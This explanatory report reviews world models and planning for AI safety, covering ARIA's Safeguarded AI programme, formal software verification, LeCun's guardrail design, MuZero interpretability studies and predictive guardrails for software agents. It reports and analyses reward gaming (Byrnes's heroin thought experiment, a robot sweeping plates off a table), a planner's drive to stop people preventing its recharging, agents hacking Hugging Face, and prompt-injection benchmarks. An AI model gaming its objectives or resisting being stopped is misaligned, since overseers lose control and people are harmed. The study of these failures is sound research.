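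In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. That strand would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for writing the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon learn most of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have selected no team. The programme instead broadened its toolkit for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems as a possible first demonstration.

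In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to the toolkit. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first application. Energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools improve.

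These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and international politics. They aren't evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. Still, the programme now starts in the area where the objections about people and missing harms are weakest. Even one commenter who found most of the original proposal premature thought its plans for software security were worth keeping.

### Software as the easier case

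A program is much easier to verify than a kitchen because its text determines what it does. The rules of the programming language define what each instruction changes, so nobody has to learn a world model of the program from data. Many useful specifications are also short, such as "the program never reads memory outside the area assigned to it".

Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. One of the verified components was seL4, the core of an operating system. But the difficulty has been the labour of writing proofs, which has grown quickly with the size of the software.

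*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. The proof for one library, for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A separate program checks every step of each proof, so it doesn't matter whether Claude understood the code or guessed well.

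A proof still covers only its stated conditions. If it rules out memory errors for inputs up to a certain size, a larger input could crash the program. Proofs about software also usually assume that the hardware works as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the chips. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so her programme also funds tools that help people inspect them.

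The same methods could prove that a shield's code computes every risk correctly from its model and never passes on an action whose risk exceeds the threshold. The proof would not show whether the cell south of the button contains lava, because the program gets that information from a camera and a neural network.

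## Whether planning makes behaviour easier to predict

A shield limits a planning system's actions, but people who work beside a robot also want to know what it will do next. Supporters often call planning systems more predictable than trained reflexes. "Predictable" has at least three meanings here, and a system can be predictable in one sense but not the others.

### Foreseeing actions, reading plans and locating failures

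An observer may be able to predict a system's next action even if the system makes no plan that anyone could read. Suppose a neural network of this kind steers a delivery robot along the same hospital corridor every day. After a week, any nurse can predict that it will turn left at the lift, but nobody knows which unusual shadow or floor pattern would make it swerve.

A reviewer may be able to read the plan before the system carries it out. The planner for Two Rooms, for example, writes out every move in advance. But in the example with the button in column 3, ten routes reach the goal in 13 moves (if there is no other lava), and an observer who hasn't seen the plan can't tell which one the planner will pick. The plan also doesn't show where failures are likely, since the encoder could misread any cell.

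Engineers may also know where a system can fail, even when they can't predict what it will do. Some robot vacuums have no plan and turn in a random direction whenever they bump into something, so nobody can foresee their path. But if the only hazard in the room is a staircase, a gate across it will keep the robot safe.

### LeCun's argument for safety by design

The best-known argument that planning makes AI controllable comes from Yann LeCun. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described the design, and he has defended it in lectures and interviews since. The argument has three premises:

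1. The system acts only by searching for actions that best meet explicit objectives.
2. Some of these objectives are guardrails, which the system can't change.
3. A world model predicts the consequences of each candidate action, so the guardrails can rule out harmful actions in advance.

In the slides for his 2024 lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun concludes that such a system is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the further training that developers use to make language models behave well. By 2026 he was emphasising prediction more. In a lecture that April, he argued that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that predicting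 consequences is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable".

### Actions that bypass the guardrails

The 2022 design doesn't fully meet the first premise. In Mode 1, a fast policy chooses actions without using the world model or the objectives. The policy learns by imitating plans made in the slower Mode 2, so a guardrail affects its actions only if it has learned the guardrail's effect. For example, a policy that learned from plans made in an empty kitchen may swing a robot arm as usual when a child walks in.

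A system that always searched would avoid this problem. The slides for LeCun's April 2026 lecture, *World Models*, present search as how AMI Labs' systems choose actions. But search is slow, and the 2022 paper included fast policies because the agent has only one world model, which can work on only one task at a time.

Guardrails can also lose out to other objectives, because the 2022 design adds everything up into one cost:

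C(s) = Σ_i u_i · IC_i(s) + Σ_j v_j · TC_j(s)

Each IC_i is a fixed cost, such as one for dangerous heat, and each TC_j is a learned estimate of future costs. A module called the configurator adjusts the weights u_i and v_j to suit the task.

Suppose a garden robot can save 20 seconds by driving over a flower bed. Each second adds a penalty of 1, and a guardrail against damaging plants adds 50. With a weight of 1 on the guardrail, the robot drives around the bed. If the configurator lowers the weight to 0.3, the guardrail adds only 15 and the robot drives over the flowers, although nobody has changed the guardrail. A designer could prevent this by making the system reject every plan that breaks a guardrail, as a shield does, instead of adding a penalty.

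### Writing harm as a cost

LeCun's examples of guardrails range from "Don't run people over" to empathy and subservience to humans, according to The Decoder. Another of his examples, a rule against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife, is fairly easy to write if the system can detect knives, people and the speed of its arm. Empathy is much harder to specify. The 2022 paper suggests giving the agent a low cost when it perceives joy in nearby people, but doesn't explain how to compute that cost.

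Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, tries to fill in the missing step. People could rate video frames on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy or in pain. Designers could train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and use it as a cost function. Byrnes argues that a capable planner might get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, since they would praise the machine and feel no pain. The planner might also make videos with odd textures that fool the network.

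Freezing the network that computes the cost protects it from tampering but also preserves its mistakes. The cost also depends on a state that a separate perception network supplies. If the perception network keeps learning, the same values in that state may come to represent something else.

Byrnes also objects to some of the drives in the paper. A robot with a drive to avoid "hunger", meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure that people can't stop it from recharging. He thinks removing this drive wouldn't be enough, because a planner with almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, does better if it keeps running and controls more resources.

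The heroin example is a thought experiment about a system far more capable than the planners tested so far. But planners already exploit errors in learned world models, and a learned cost is another network they can exploit. A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might address these problems.

### Where MuZero's predictions go wrong

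Even a perfectly written guardrail works only if the world model predicts the relevant consequences correctly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's learned model in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout. The study compared the total reward the model predicted with the reward the game would actually give, for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games. The errors grew as MuZero became less likely to choose a sequence. Even for MuZero's own behaviour, the predictions were very accurate only over short horizons.

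The researchers then ran MuZero's search without its policy network. They also replaced its value network with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this search failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the real game as its model. The policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions whose results the model predicts well.

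This gives engineers a rough idea of where to expect failures, namely in plans unlike anything the agent normally does. A system could flag such plans for a person to check, but an emergency may call for that kind of plan.

He and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models trained in other ways. The joint-embedding models that LeCun prefers, for example, learn to predict encodings of images instead of rewards. But searches have found adversarial plans in these models too, so they can be wrong about the plans that the planner considers.

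### Looking at the imagined states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) made MuZero's rollouts visible by training it together with a network that turns latent states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurry after 20. They were worse in Atari games, where the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurred in Ms. Pacman even before the model had predicted anything. Positions from early in training, which were unfamiliar to the final model, also gave poorer pictures.

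MuZero still played well because its search made up for some of the errors, although very large search trees could weaken its play. A system can therefore be competent even if people can't read its plans. Someone reviewing a Breakout plan from these pictures would see the bricks but not the ball, so they couldn't tell why the paddle was moving. Guei and colleagues had trained these latent states to contain enough information for a picture. Ordinary MuZero doesn't have this training, so its plans may be even harder to read.

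### Forecasting an agent from its plan

An agent's plan can help predict its actions even when the plan is imperfect. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) trained networks to forecast the next five actions of agents that play Sokoban, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right. Forecasts for MuZero were correct in 40% of cases when the forecaster received only the current state and action. Also giving it the rollout that MuZero's search had visited most often raised this to 87%. The forecasts can't always be right, partly because MuZero searches again before every move and may switch to another plan.

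However, Chung and colleagues found that two agents without a planner were even easier to forecast. They ran each agent for five steps in a separately trained world model and gave the forecaster the result, which worked better than reading the planning agents' plans. An agent therefore doesn't have to plan for others to foresee its actions, as long as they have a copy of its policy and an accurate world model.

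When the researchers deliberately made the world models worse, forecasts of an agent's actions based on its plan generally lost less accuracy than forecasts based on simulation. An agent tends to follow its plan even if the plan contains wrong predictions. This favours planning in the many real settings where nobody has an accurate model.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random floor tile blue, which had no effect on the game, and forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The planning agents' rollouts helped with this forecast, but the internal states of the two agents without planners did not, probably because the tile didn't affect their reward. However, the researchers had trained the world model to predict the whole picture, including the tile, and MuZero isn't usually trained that way.

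All the forecasters were neural networks trained on up to 50,000 recorded steps. The experiment doesn't show how much a person could predict from the same rollouts.

### Plans in a network without a planner

DRC, one of the two agents without a built-in planner, does plan, although nobody gave it a world model or a search procedure. It is a recurrent network that runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the 32 numbers that each layer of such an agent stores for each square of the board. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from these numbers the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

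The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. In levels with a short and a long route, they changed the stored numbers to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and point the first step towards the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials. In a similar test with boxes, it pushed the box the long way round in 80.6% of trials. Edits with random vectors of similar size had these effects in only 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

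DRC learned to plan even though it was trained to map states directly to actions. LeCun's 2026 slides describe such systems as having "no way to imagine the effect of actions", so these results weaken the contrast he draws between them and systems designed to plan. A system may be planning even if its design doesn't include a planner. A learned policy inside a larger planning system might also make its own plans, in which case the official log would not contain every plan that affects the system's behaviour.

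With an explicit planner, people still have the advantage of knowing where to look for the plan. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts the agent used, and it helped that DRC's layers have the same 8-by-8 layout as the board. The arrows don't show the order of the moves, and some plans had gaps. Probes can find only concepts that researchers have thought to name and label, whereas the designers of the Two Rooms system named its concepts from the start.

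### Foreseeing the result but not the move

Better planning can make individual actions harder to foresee. Suppose a beginner plays chess against a strong program. The beginner can't reliably foresee the program's moves, because anyone who could do that could play just as well. But the beginner can be almost certain of losing. When two beginners play, many of the moves are obvious captures, but either player could win.

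A deeper search finds actions whose benefits appear many steps later, so an observer who doesn't look as far ahead sees no reason for them. In Two Rooms, walking away from the goal to reach the button looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know about the door. But a better search also reaches the goal from more starting positions, so the result depends less on details the observer doesn't know.

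This is a general argument, not an experimental finding, and it assumes that the world model is accurate. If the model is wrong, more search may only produce a plan that looks better because it exploits the model's errors. The observer also has to know the planner's objective, which may differ from the one its designers intended.

Suppose a robot has to clear four plates from a table. It loses 1 point per second, plus 100 points for each plate still on the table at the end.

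| Plan | Seconds | Plates left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| Carry the plates to the kitchen | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Sweep the plates onto the floor | 5 | 0 | **5** |

A weak search that tries only familiar grasping movements might find the second plan, and the designers would think their objective was fine. A stronger search finds the third. A better world model wouldn't help, because the robot may already predict the broken plates correctly, but its objective doesn't count them. If the designers add a penalty of 100 points for each broken plate, the total penalty for sweeping is 405. Stacking the plates on the floor in 40 seconds has a total penalty of only 40, so the robot would do that instead of going to the kitchen.

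LeCun's comments on recent accidents raise the same issue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that agents in such incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. If he is right, these agents followed the objectives people gave them and still weren't safe. He could answer that his own design includes guardrail objectives, which these agents lacked, but its safety would then depend on somebody writing the right guardrails, which his critics consider an unsolved problem.

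### Logging, vetoing and changing goals

Proponents of planning can reply that mistakes in an objective are easier to find and correct when the plan and the objective are explicit. If a system records its observations, its plans and the random numbers used in its search, engineers can replay a decision and find which part went wrong. In the earlier example where the encoder swaps the lava and the button, the log would contain a plan through a cell labelled "button" where the camera image shows lava. With a reflex network, engineers would have the image and the move but no stated reason for the move.

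People can also veto a plan before the system acts. Chung and colleagues suggest using forecasts to interrupt an agent in time, but warn that false alarms could lead people to shut it down needlessly. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and a checker catches 99% of dangerous plans but also flags 1% of safe ones. It would raise about ten false alarms for every dangerous plan it caught.

Vetoes are also awkward to combine with model-predictive control, which replans constantly. A person who approves a ten-step plan may have approved only one step of what the robot will do. The system could ask for approval again whenever its plan changes, but this would slow it down.

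The clearest advantage of explicit planning is that people can change the goal without retraining. LeCun's 2022 paper argues that designing an objective is much simpler than programming a complete behaviour, and that an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. In Two Rooms, a user could replace "reach the goal" with "reach the button" in the formula, and the same planner would immediately search for a new route.

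Giving a planning system a new goal works only if its world model represents whatever the goal mentions and nothing else in the system depends on the old one. MuZero meets neither condition, because its latent states, value estimates and policy all come from training on a particular reward. LeCun's design would do better, since its world model learns mainly by observation. But its learned cost estimates and fast policies would still reflect the old objectives until engineers retrained them. Someone who adds a guardrail to such a system would therefore need to know which of its actions come from a new search and which from a policy trained before the guardrail existed.

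## Evidence from robots, vehicles and software agents

In real applications, some systems use a world model to plan before they act. Others were only trained or tested in one, so their results don't show how well planning works at the moment of action. Most studies report how accurate the predictions are or how many tasks the system completes, and few measure the harm it avoids.

### Robot arms that plan towards a picture

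V-JEPA 2-AC, the joint-embedding model that learned from 62 hours of robot video, plans before it acts. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two labs that don't appear in that video. The robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its gripper. The cross-entropy method (CEM) then searches for the action whose predicted result, once encoded, is closest to the encoded picture. The robot replans after every action.

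The comparison system, Octo, is a policy that imitates demonstrations and has no world model. Each figure combines ten trials in each lab.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

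Twenty trials leave a lot of uncertainty, since 13 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two systems learned from very different data.

Assran and colleagues ran the same search with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, even with only 80 candidates per round, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800 candidates per round, which is still far too slow to catch a cup that has started to tip. A pick-and-place attempt has 18 actions, so planning one takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos.

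The search looked only one action ahead. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so people did the long-range planning. They also limited each move to about 13 cm, because larger moves were unlike those in the model's training data, and tried camera positions by hand until one worked well. The model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and it can get this wrong when the robot's base is out of view.

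All these figures measure task completion, so a gripper that misses the cup and one that knocks it off the table both count as one failure.

### Foresight for robots that imitate

Most robot arms that learn to handle objects now do so by imitation. *Imagining Before Acting* (Pan, 2026) describes ForesightIL, which adds a world model to a policy trained by imitation without changing the policy. The policy proposes several action sequences, the world model predicts where each one leads, and a value network ranks the results by how many steps seem to remain. Counting steps works better than comparing pictures when, for example, a cup is next to the cupboard where it belongs but the cupboard door is still closed.

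The system estimates the world model's error from the model's internal activations and runs the full planner only where the prediction seems untrustworthy. This worked as well as planning at every step, while running the full planner about half as often. ForesightIL did substantially better than the policy alone in four sets of simulated tasks and on two real-robot tasks. Alrasheed and colleagues, whose model also chose among a policy's proposals, found that the benefit carried over to slightly altered versions of their simulated tasks.

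ForesightIL's method of deciding when to plan saves computation but is questionable as a safety measure. The system searches most where the world model is least reliable, which risks model exploitation, even if taking the candidates from the policy reduces that risk. A more cautious robot might stop in those situations or ask a person.

Pan also reports that a world model can predict very well without using actions at all. Suppose that in every training video the gripper closes when it reaches a cup. A model can then predict the closing from the image alone. If a planner uses the model to simulate keeping the gripper open, the model may still predict a closed gripper, which leaves the planner no basis for choosing between opening and closing it. Researchers can detect this fault by swapping the actions and checking whether the prediction changes, but not by measuring accuracy on recorded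 videos.

### Simulators for testing cars and robots

Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, announced a learned simulator called the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates environments in which Waymo can simulate its driving software. In one example, the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. The simulation begins with a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar (laser scanner) images. Waymo wants to study rare situations like this that its cars have never encountered.

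Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously and billions more in simulation, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. The article also notes that Waymo's announcement of the new simulator included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, so the announcement gives no evidence that the simulator has prevented collisions. A lower crash rate on real roads wouldn't show that it had, since the drop could also come from better sensors, other software changes or more real driving. Wayve, a British driving-software company, has also built learned simulators, called GAIA, and would have the same difficulty showing what they contribute to safety.

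*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, uses a video model as a simulator to predict what a two-armed robot's camera would show as a policy controls the robot. To validate the simulator, the team compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the policy on five tasks. It accurately predicted the versions' relative performance, including in unfamiliar scenes. The team also used it to look for unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk.

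Correct rankings help in choosing between policies, but they don't show that any of them is safe. A simulator could rank all eight versions correctly and still underestimate how often each one crushes a cup.

Using the same simulator for training and testing is riskier still. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University, give the example of a model that underestimates skidding in rain. A car trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and that car will score well when tested in the same model. The brief adds that a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle may have to rely on the seller's own simulator, because only the seller knows the details of the shuttle's sensors and software. The agency then can't easily tell a robust vehicle from one that does well only under conditions the seller chose.

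### A driving planner with scrambled futures

*ForeDrive* (2026) presents a driving planner that uses a world model to choose a path. The model predicts latent states for several future moments. To find out how the planner uses these predictions, the researchers altered only the predictions and measured the effect across 12,147 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives.

With normal predictions, the planner scored 89.4. Giving it encodings of what really happened next added only 0.2 points, though the planner had learned to work with predicted states and may not have made full use of the real ones. Shuffling the order of the future moments didn't change the score. This suggests the planner wasn't using the predictions to work out when another car would cross its path.

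Removing the predictions lowered the planner's score, mainly because it became more cautious and made slower progress rather than because of collisions. Wrong predictions were more dangerous than missing ones. When the predictions looked normal but didn't fit the scene, the planner still relied on them, and its score for keeping enough time to avoid a collision fell sharply.

These results come from recorded scenes, where no other driver reacts to the planned path. Wang and colleagues warn that such scores, even those designed to reflect collisions, differ from collisions counted while a car is driving.

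### Language models that simulate shops and households

Software agents act by clicking, typing or running commands, so a language model can serve as their world model by predicting the next state as text. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in text environments including ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (an online shop).

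The table gives the percentage of next states that each model predicted exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received three examples in its prompt. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on 40,000 recorded episodes per environment, or 70,000 for WebShop. The last column shows how well plans made in the fine-tuned model transferred to the real environment. The researchers let seven agents solve tasks inside the model, replayed their actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment.

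| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Transfer of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that fine-tuned world models outperform prompted ones, and calls this one of the field's most consistent findings.

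But accuracy was a poor guide to whether plans would work. The fine-tuned model predicted WebShop more accurately than TextWorld, yet its WebShop plans transferred much worse. This is partly because the same situation in TextWorld can be described in several ways, and the test counted every different wording as an error. TextWorld's tasks were also so easy that the agents solved 99% of them. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes training world models so that an agent makes the same decision after the predicted state as after the real one.

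In WebShop, the main problem was predicting search results, which depend on a catalogue the model can't access. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the transfer ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model was given a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent hasn't observed, such as the contents of a closed drawer. An agent on a real website would rarely have that information.

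Transfer also depended on which agent was acting. The training episodes came from GPT-4o, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which made more unusual moves, had a ratio of only 0.16 in WebShop. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, adding training episodes from other agents raised its ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

### Predicting the consequences of a click

Li and colleagues then used the world model to check an irreversible action before the agent took it. In WebShop, the episode ends at checkout, so a wrong purchase can't be undone. The agent simulated the checkout first and bought the item only if the world model predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 51.0% to 53.3% and GPT-4-turbo's from 17.7% to 33.3%. With up to 50 checks, the gains shrank to 0.5 points for GPT-5 and 7.9 for GPT-4-turbo. The researchers think repeated checking changes the agent's behaviour in ways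 that make the world model's predictions less reliable. The figures count correct purchases, so they don't show how many wrong ones the checks prevented.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with harmful actions. In one of its examples, an agent setting up a Python project changes the whole computer's Python version. The action looks harmless because the project now runs, but other programs that depend on the old version stop working.

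SafePred has a language model predict how each proposed action will change the screen and affect the rest of the task. The model also lists any safety rules the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If every proposed action scores above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again. This works like a shield, except that a language model predicts the outcomes and judges whether they break a rule.

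Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. On one of them, WASP, agents also completed up to 21.4% more of their work than with guardrails that check only the current state and action. WASP tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and the researchers class all of its attacks as short-term risks. The gain on WASP is therefore evidence that the method reviews actions well, but not that it can predict delayed harm like the broken Python installation.

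### When warnings don't make agents safer

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with newer models under three conditions. The agent worked without predictions, could ask for them as advice, or could have its actions vetoed based on them. In the table, the office columns give a score from 0 to 100 for following safety rules in digital work. The household columns give the percentage of simulated chores that the agent completed and that the researchers could confirm as safe.

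| Agent | Office: none | Advice | Veto | Household: none | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

The veto improved the office scores of all four agents, so such guardrails can be useful, despite what the paper's title may suggest. In the household, only Gemini clearly benefited. Small differences there mean little, because GPT-5.6-Terra scored 5.5 points lower in the advice setting than without predictions, even though it never asked for advice and so received no predictions.

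But the veto also lowered GLM's task completion in the office from 85.7 to 77.3 points, and it raised the average number of tokens per task to about six times the original in the office and three times in the household.

Task success was also a poor guide to safety in the household tests. Without predictions, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 97.5% of the chores, but the researchers could confirm only 27.5% as both completed and safe. Excluding runs whose safety they couldn't judge, the figure was still only 29.4%.

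Advice often changed what the agents did without making it safer. In the office tasks, agents that asked for a prediction changed their action about 90% of the time, but safety improved in at most 20% of the relevant cases by the paper's measure.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in both the predictions and how agents used them. Prediction models could be accurate overall and still miss many risks, because most actions are harmless. If 5 of 100 actions are dangerous, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but detects none of the dangerous ones. Predictions about the more distant future were also much less reliable.

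When the researchers then corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, probably because any warning, right or wrong, makes an agent reconsider. This could also explain some of SafePred's benefit. Even when the researchers verified predictions in a sandbox, agents broke safety rules later in the task, because checking one action doesn't make the following ones safe. Qian and colleagues' agents had similar trouble using an exact copy of their environment.

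### How a wrong prediction becomes an accident

Wang and colleagues' survey of 163 works concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because an error has to pass through a whole decision process before it causes harm. They divide this process into six stages. A warehouse robot approaching a crate could go wrong at any of them:

1. Data and observations: the training recordings contain few partly hidden crates, or the camera image arrives late.
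2. State and memory: the robot loses track of the crate when a shelf hides it.
3. Dynamics and imagination: the world model predicts a clear path.
4. Evaluation and planning: the planner gives the path through the crate the best score.
5. Action and control: the brakes respond too late.
6. Feedback and update: the log blames a faulty wheel, so the next version of the model learns nothing about crates.

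In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. A collision alone doesn't identify that stage, so they want systems to record everything from the observation to the outcome. Their framework also covers deliberate attacks, which can enter at any stage. They stress that a system that copes with random faults may still fail against an attacker who adapts to its defences.

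An error of 10 cm in a crate's predicted position makes no difference in an empty hall but can be decisive in a narrow aisle. The survey calls an error "decision critical" if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plan the system considers safest. To find such errors, Wang and colleagues propose running the same candidate plans in the learned model and in an independent simulator, then measuring how much worse the model's choice is than the best available plan. Li and colleagues did part of this by replaying plans, but they measured success rather than danger.

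The survey also sorts evidence by how far along this chain it reaches. The first level covers tests of a model's predictions, and the second covers tests of the plans the model selects, such as those in *ForeDrive*. The robot trials reach the third level, which covers executed behaviour. The fourth covers long-term operation, including whether monitors raise the alarm in time and whether a software update brings back an old fault. Wang and colleagues found little evidence at the fourth level, and no evaluation that connected all the levels using one definition of harm.

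A record without accidents is limited evidence of safety because it covers only the version, conditions and amount of use that people tested. A robot can also avoid collisions by stopping at every shadow, so the survey recommends reporting unnecessary stops and completed tasks alongside accidents.

### What regulators and safety engineers lack

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. Older benchmarks such as VBench measure whether generated video looks good and matches the prompt, but not whether it obeys the laws of physics. Newer ones such as VideoPhy test physical common sense, but a model can score high and still have weaknesses that appear when conditions change.

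The brief therefore recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, develop shared tests, that independent evaluators both choose the test conditions and run the tests, and that rigorous field testing remain compulsory in the meantime. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, heads World Labs, which sells world models, so the admission that current tests are inadequate comes partly from within the industry.

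In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, University of York researcher Zou (2026) argues that better benchmarks would leave part of the problem unsolved. Zou distinguishes prediction from assurance, which means building justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended setting. Engineers usually present the argument and evidence for this in a document called a safety case. It has to state the conditions it relies on, such as a minimum visibility, and what the system will do when they no longer hold. Most world models don't represent such conditions explicitly.

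Zou also argues that assurance needs knowledge of causes, while world models mostly learn correlations. Suppose drivers in the training recordings slowed down in fog and had no more crashes than usual. A model could learn that fog is harmless, which would be badly wrong for a car that kept its speed. The objection applies less to the effects of a system's own actions if the training data include enough different actions in the same conditions. A model trained on recordings of cars driving through fog at many speeds could learn that speed matters there.

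Zou proposes "structural causal world models" as a remedy. A symbolic state already meets part of the requirement, because engineers can write visible_to(car, 50 metres) as a predicate and require the car to slow down whenever it is false. They would still have to show that the network evaluating it is accurate in fog.
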